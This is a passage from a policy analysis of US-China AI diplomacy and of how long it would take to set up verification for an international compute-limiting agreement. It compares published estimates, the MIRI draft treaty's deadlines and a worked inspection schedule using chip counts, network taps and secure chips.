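| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits | A published agenda or result |
| Testing of models | An American expectation that the two sides will exchange good practice | Shared tests, access to each other's models |
| Military decisions | An understanding that humans must be involved | A written text, any way to check compliance |
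| Compute | Nothing | Declarations, limits, inspections |

The expectation about testing comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's 10 November speech, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. No public account of a November round seems to have appeared by early December.

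The evidence for the military understanding is Bessent's description. The understanding does not appear in any of the written statements released after the November summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). It would also be among the hardest commitments to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort.

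The incident channel could create some of the institutions a compute agreement needs. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably dedicated technical staff. A compute agreement would require the same kind of domestic reporting and could use the same staff to pass on questions about a suspicious result.

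The Chinese and US governments differ on what their AI talks are for. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance and wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. President Trump said in September that the United States would not slow down and that it leads by at least a year. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters.

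Daley expects monitoring to be hardest to negotiate in that situation. A country that believes a short lead will become a lasting advantage gains little from telling its rival what it is doing. Early warning is worth more to a country that expects its rival to catch up anyway. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A few days later, Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the competition.

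## How long setup would take for AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit compute, they would still have to build the means to check compliance. Published estimates of how long this would take range from weeks to several years, mainly because some measure the time until an inspector first enters a data centre, while others measure the time until a verifier can tell what the chips are computing.

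### What the published estimates measure

The most direct forecast is in a 2023 report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre. The report considered CHARTS, a proposed agreement between the United States, its allies and China that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI. Some of its figures came from the researcher Oliver Guest, who had described CHARTS in a report earlier that year.

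A newer figure is one to two years to develop the verification technology in *AI 2040: Plan A*, according to a news summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The plan is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction.

| Source | Estimate | Period it covers |
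|---|---|---|
| Guest | 70% chance of six months or less | Agreement to entry into force |
| Bristol AI Safety Centre | About 6 months | Creation of the inspectorate to first audit |
| Bristol AI Safety Centre | 6–12 months; 1–3 months with preparation | Entry into force to working oversight |
| Scher and Thiergart | Immediately | Access to a site to first inspection |
| Cankaya | Weeks or months | Deployment of network taps and related equipment |
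| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | 1–2 years | Development of verification technology |
| Harack and colleagues | A few years | Start of serious work to verifiable rules on data-centre computation |
| Scher and colleagues | 2–5 years; months for less secure versions | Development of monitoring features in chips |

The Bristol figure for a first audit is based on intuition, as its author says. The figure for full oversight is hard to reconcile with CHARTS, whose requirements include chips that log their own activity. By Aarne and colleagues' estimates, a log that a rival could rely on is five and a half to eight years away. Six to twelve months is a plausible setup time for an inspectorate that counts chips, but not for one that reads secure logs from them.

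Guest's 70% also looks high compared with past treaties. The INF Treaty entered into force within six months of signature, but the IAEA's statute, START I, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test ban and New START did not. Guest was considering governments already alarmed about extreme risks from AI, and such governments might ratify faster. Even so, he expected them to take about four years to negotiate the agreement.

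Cankaya gives "weeks or months" as a design requirement rather than a forecast, and the figure excludes the testing for false alarms that he wants done beforehand.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation would be verifiable after five years of serious effort, though they think a few years could be enough. They deliberately assume a difficult case, in which developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve rapidly, and the rules cover secret military work. Verification might be ready sooner for an agreement that capped only the largest training runs.

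The estimates also assume different standards of success. Plan A would track 98.5% of chips, according to the news summary. The untracked 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 300,000 chips. If someone gathered them in one place, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two hours, but would need about three months to reach 10²⁷. A verifier with this coverage might be able to enforce a high ceiling years before it could enforce the MIRI draft's lower one.

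### The deadlines in the MIRI draft

Article V of the MIRI draft treaty gives each state 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days.

The notes to Article V suggest doing this in stages, and an appendix contains another timetable that conflicts with the article.

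| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Article V | Staged option in the notes | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 120 | Day 10 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Day 120 | Day 40 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Day 120 | No date | Day 10 |
| 100 | Day 120 | No date | Day 100 |
| 16 | Day 120 | No date | Year 2 |

The appendix's dates closely follow the time each cluster would need to break the ban. On the draft's assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 would take 117 days. This is a sensible way to set priorities, because each cluster is registered at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. But the dates do not reflect how long setup takes. Scher and colleagues expect that locating the large data centres would take days or weeks, so states could meet the first deadline only by preparing their lists before the treaty took effect.

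Article V is too strict for small clusters. Scher and colleagues want clusters below 1,000 chips moved into larger monitored sites, and acknowledge that this may require new data-centre capacity. If 5% of the world's chips were in such clusters (an illustrative share), about a million chips would have to move, and their new sites would need 1.3 gigawatts of power. That is nearly a tenth of the capacity of the 96 data centres on Epoch AI's list.

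Each planned transfer also requires 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. With 1,000 transfers, the body would have to approve more than nine a day for the remaining 106 days.

The draft sets no deadline for staffing the technical body. If the body started hiring when the agreement entered into force and took seven months to send out inspectors, as the OPCW did after it decided to expand, the first registers would arrive about three months before anyone could check them. The draft also leaves several technical matters to unwritten annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories.

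For challenge inspections, the host has 24 hours to open the site once the treaty's Executive Council calls for the visit. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

Scher and colleagues' staged plan orders the work more realistically, though it has no dates. The two countries would first confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres and notify each other of major training runs. They would then test ways of verifying chip use. The treaty's main measures would take effect only after those tests, so much of the work would be finished before the 120 days began. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles the communication channels in this plan, but the two governments have not announced any exchange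 of data-centre information.

### A worked schedule

A simple schedule for setup is

total time = entry into force + the longest of staffing, equipment and access + baseline.

The three middle tasks can proceed in parallel, so only the longest one adds to the total setup time. Buying cameras a month sooner doesn't shorten setup if the inspectors are still in training.

For the baseline, suppose that states declare 500 sites and that 25 teams of inspectors spend five days on each, including travel. The first round of visits then takes

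500 × 5 ÷ 25 = 100 days.

With ten people per team, this requires 250 inspectors, somewhat more than the 200 the United States had for the INF Treaty. Five days per site may be optimistic, since the Americans needed about nine team-days per site for the INF Treaty's baseline inspections.

The same formula can compare three approaches. Inspectors could begin by only counting chips, engineers could retrofit network taps to existing data centres, or the parties could wait for new chips that report securely on themselves. All the inputs are illustrative:

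- Entry into force takes six months.
- Without preparation, the other work starts only at entry into force. Staffing takes seven months and access laws take six. Network taps and the computers that check their records take 24 months to develop, test and manufacture, and secure chips take 36.
- With preparation, only the exchange of inspectors' names and visas remains at entry into force, which takes one month.
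- Installing and testing the taps takes a team ten days per site, or 200 days in all. Inspectors finish counting the chips while engineers are still developing the taps, so the count adds no time.
- Replacing existing chips with secure ones takes four years.

| Approach | Entry into force | Longest remaining task | Baseline, installation or replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only, unprepared | 6 months | 7 months | 3 months | 16 months |
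| Inspection only, prepared | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| Retrofitted taps, unprepared | 6 months | 24 months | 7 months | 37 months |
| Retrofitted taps, prepared | 6 months | 1 month | 7 months | 14 months |
| New chips, unprepared | 6 months | 36 months | 48 months | 7½ years |
| New chips, prepared | 6 months | 1 month | 48 months | About 4½ years |

Preparing before an agreement is signed saves six months for an inspection-only start and almost two years for network taps. The work still takes as long, but more of it happens before signing. Prepared governments could have taps working sooner after signing than unprepared governments could finish counting chips.

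Unprepared governments would need a total of 25 months to set up taps if development took one year, and 49 months if it took three.

Relying on new chips with secure reporting would take too long to be the main plan, and it would not cover old chips. If every chip made from now on had secure reporting and total computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, today's chips would provide less than 3% of the total after four years. They would still be equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Their owners would have to scrap them, switch them off or accept another form of monitoring. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if states were already tracking those chips.

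Some inputs matter much more than others. Changing one at a time in the unprepared, inspection-only case gives:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| No change | 16 months |
| 50 teams instead of 25 | 15 months |
| 96 sites instead of 500 | 14 months |
| Nine days per site instead of five | 19 months |
| Entry into force takes 10 months, as with New START | 20 months |
| Access laws take 18 months, as in the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 27 months |
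| 5,000 sites instead of 500 | Almost 4 years |
| Entry into force takes as long as for the Chemical Weapons Convention | About 5 years |

Doubling the number of inspectors saves less than two months, while slow ratification can add years. Governments could avoid ratification by making a political commitment, as they did with the interim Iran deal, which took effect in eight weeks. But a political commitment would not by itself give foreign inspectors a legal right to enter a private data centre.

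The number of sites depends on the smallest cluster the agreement covers. A threshold as low as 16 chips could produce thousands of sites, though inspectors would need less time at each. If there were 5,000 small sites and each visit took one day instead of five, 25 teams would need 200 days to visit them all.

### What preparation shortens

Prototypes and inspectors trained in advance reduce the time needed for equipment and staffing. Draft rules on access, sampling and disputes also save time, because negotiators can edit them and legislators can turn them into law.

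Adversarial testing, in which a team tries to defeat the equipment, adds work at the start but can prevent a much longer delay. If someone discovers a serious flaw after the taps are installed, teams may have to revisit all 500 sites, which would take another 200 days.

Trial visits at a few volunteer data centres would show how long an inspection takes. If each site takes nine days instead of five, the whole baseline takes 80 days longer. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent from nuclear arms control, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

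Preparation has to start early to avoid a long delay after signature. If network taps need two years and work begins a year before signature, the equipment is ready a year after signature, when the agreement has already been in force for six months. Installation then takes seven months, so setup finishes 19 months after signature. If negotiations took four years, as Guest expected, engineers who started at the beginning could finish the equipment well before signature. In a crisis, the two governments might negotiate an agreement in weeks and then wait years for the equipment.

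States can do some of this work without a treaty. Scher and colleagues recommend that governments start tracking AI chips, work with manufacturers on chip security, recruit people with monitoring skills and share the locations of large data centres. They also advise against building covert data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major American AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification technology as the way for rivals to do this. Amodo builds such technology, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also includes faster development of verification technology.

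Two current projects address the equipment part of the schedule. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a method that checks reruns while allowing for small numerical differences. Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

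These projects can show whether the components work together and how they fail, but they are much smaller than a system for hundreds of data centres.

Amodo says that engineers also need governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, such as that certain chips are only running inference, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Some tools can check several claims, while others can check only one. If governments put off the choice until they negotiate, engineers may already have spent two years on equipment for a different rule.

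### What to do while the system is unfinished

In the unprepared schedule, inspectors finish counting chips after 16 months, but the taps are not fully installed until month 37. During the 21 months in between, the verifier would know where the declared chips are but have little evidence of what they are computing.

The parties could keep chips switched off or limit the links between them during that time, but idling all 20.2 million chips would cost about $1–2 billion a day at Lucid Computing's price of $2–4 per chip-hour. Governments would probably shut down only the sites that worried them most. Scher and colleagues suggest that large data centres previously used for frontier training may need the closest monitoring, since they could contribute most to a forbidden run.

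Controls on new chips could start before inspectors had visited every data centre. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate existing ones, and require all of them to go to data centres that both sides can audit. The article calls the first step easy, though China would have to accept auditors at its own factories.

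Controlling supply early would be valuable because the stock of computing power grows quickly. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's computing power would more than triple during the 16 months that an inspection-only start would take without preparation. The MIRI draft would halt chip production at any factory that inspectors could not yet monitor. Without preparation, that could mean closing production lines for months while the inspectorate hired staff.

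In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the most robust way to stop the development of more powerful AI would be to stop making the chips and stop maintaining the factories that produce them. He argued that there may be only a few years left, which is too little time to look for a perfect technical solution.

A production halt would be simpler to check than a limit on training, because inspectors would only have to watch a small number of factories. It would also keep the search for hidden chips from getting harder. But it would not stop anyone from using existing chips, so the parties would also need controls on those.

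Verifiers could also start collecting evidence before they can examine it. If Cankaya's network taps were ready a year before the sealed environment, the parties could install them and require owners to keep the matching data. Auditors could check the stored records once the environment was working, and the prospect of that check would discourage cheating during the wait.

Until the taps were ready, owners could give the verifier hashes of their own training records. The records could be false from the start, so the hashes would be most useful where inspectors could check the records against independent evidence, such as power readings or staff interviews.
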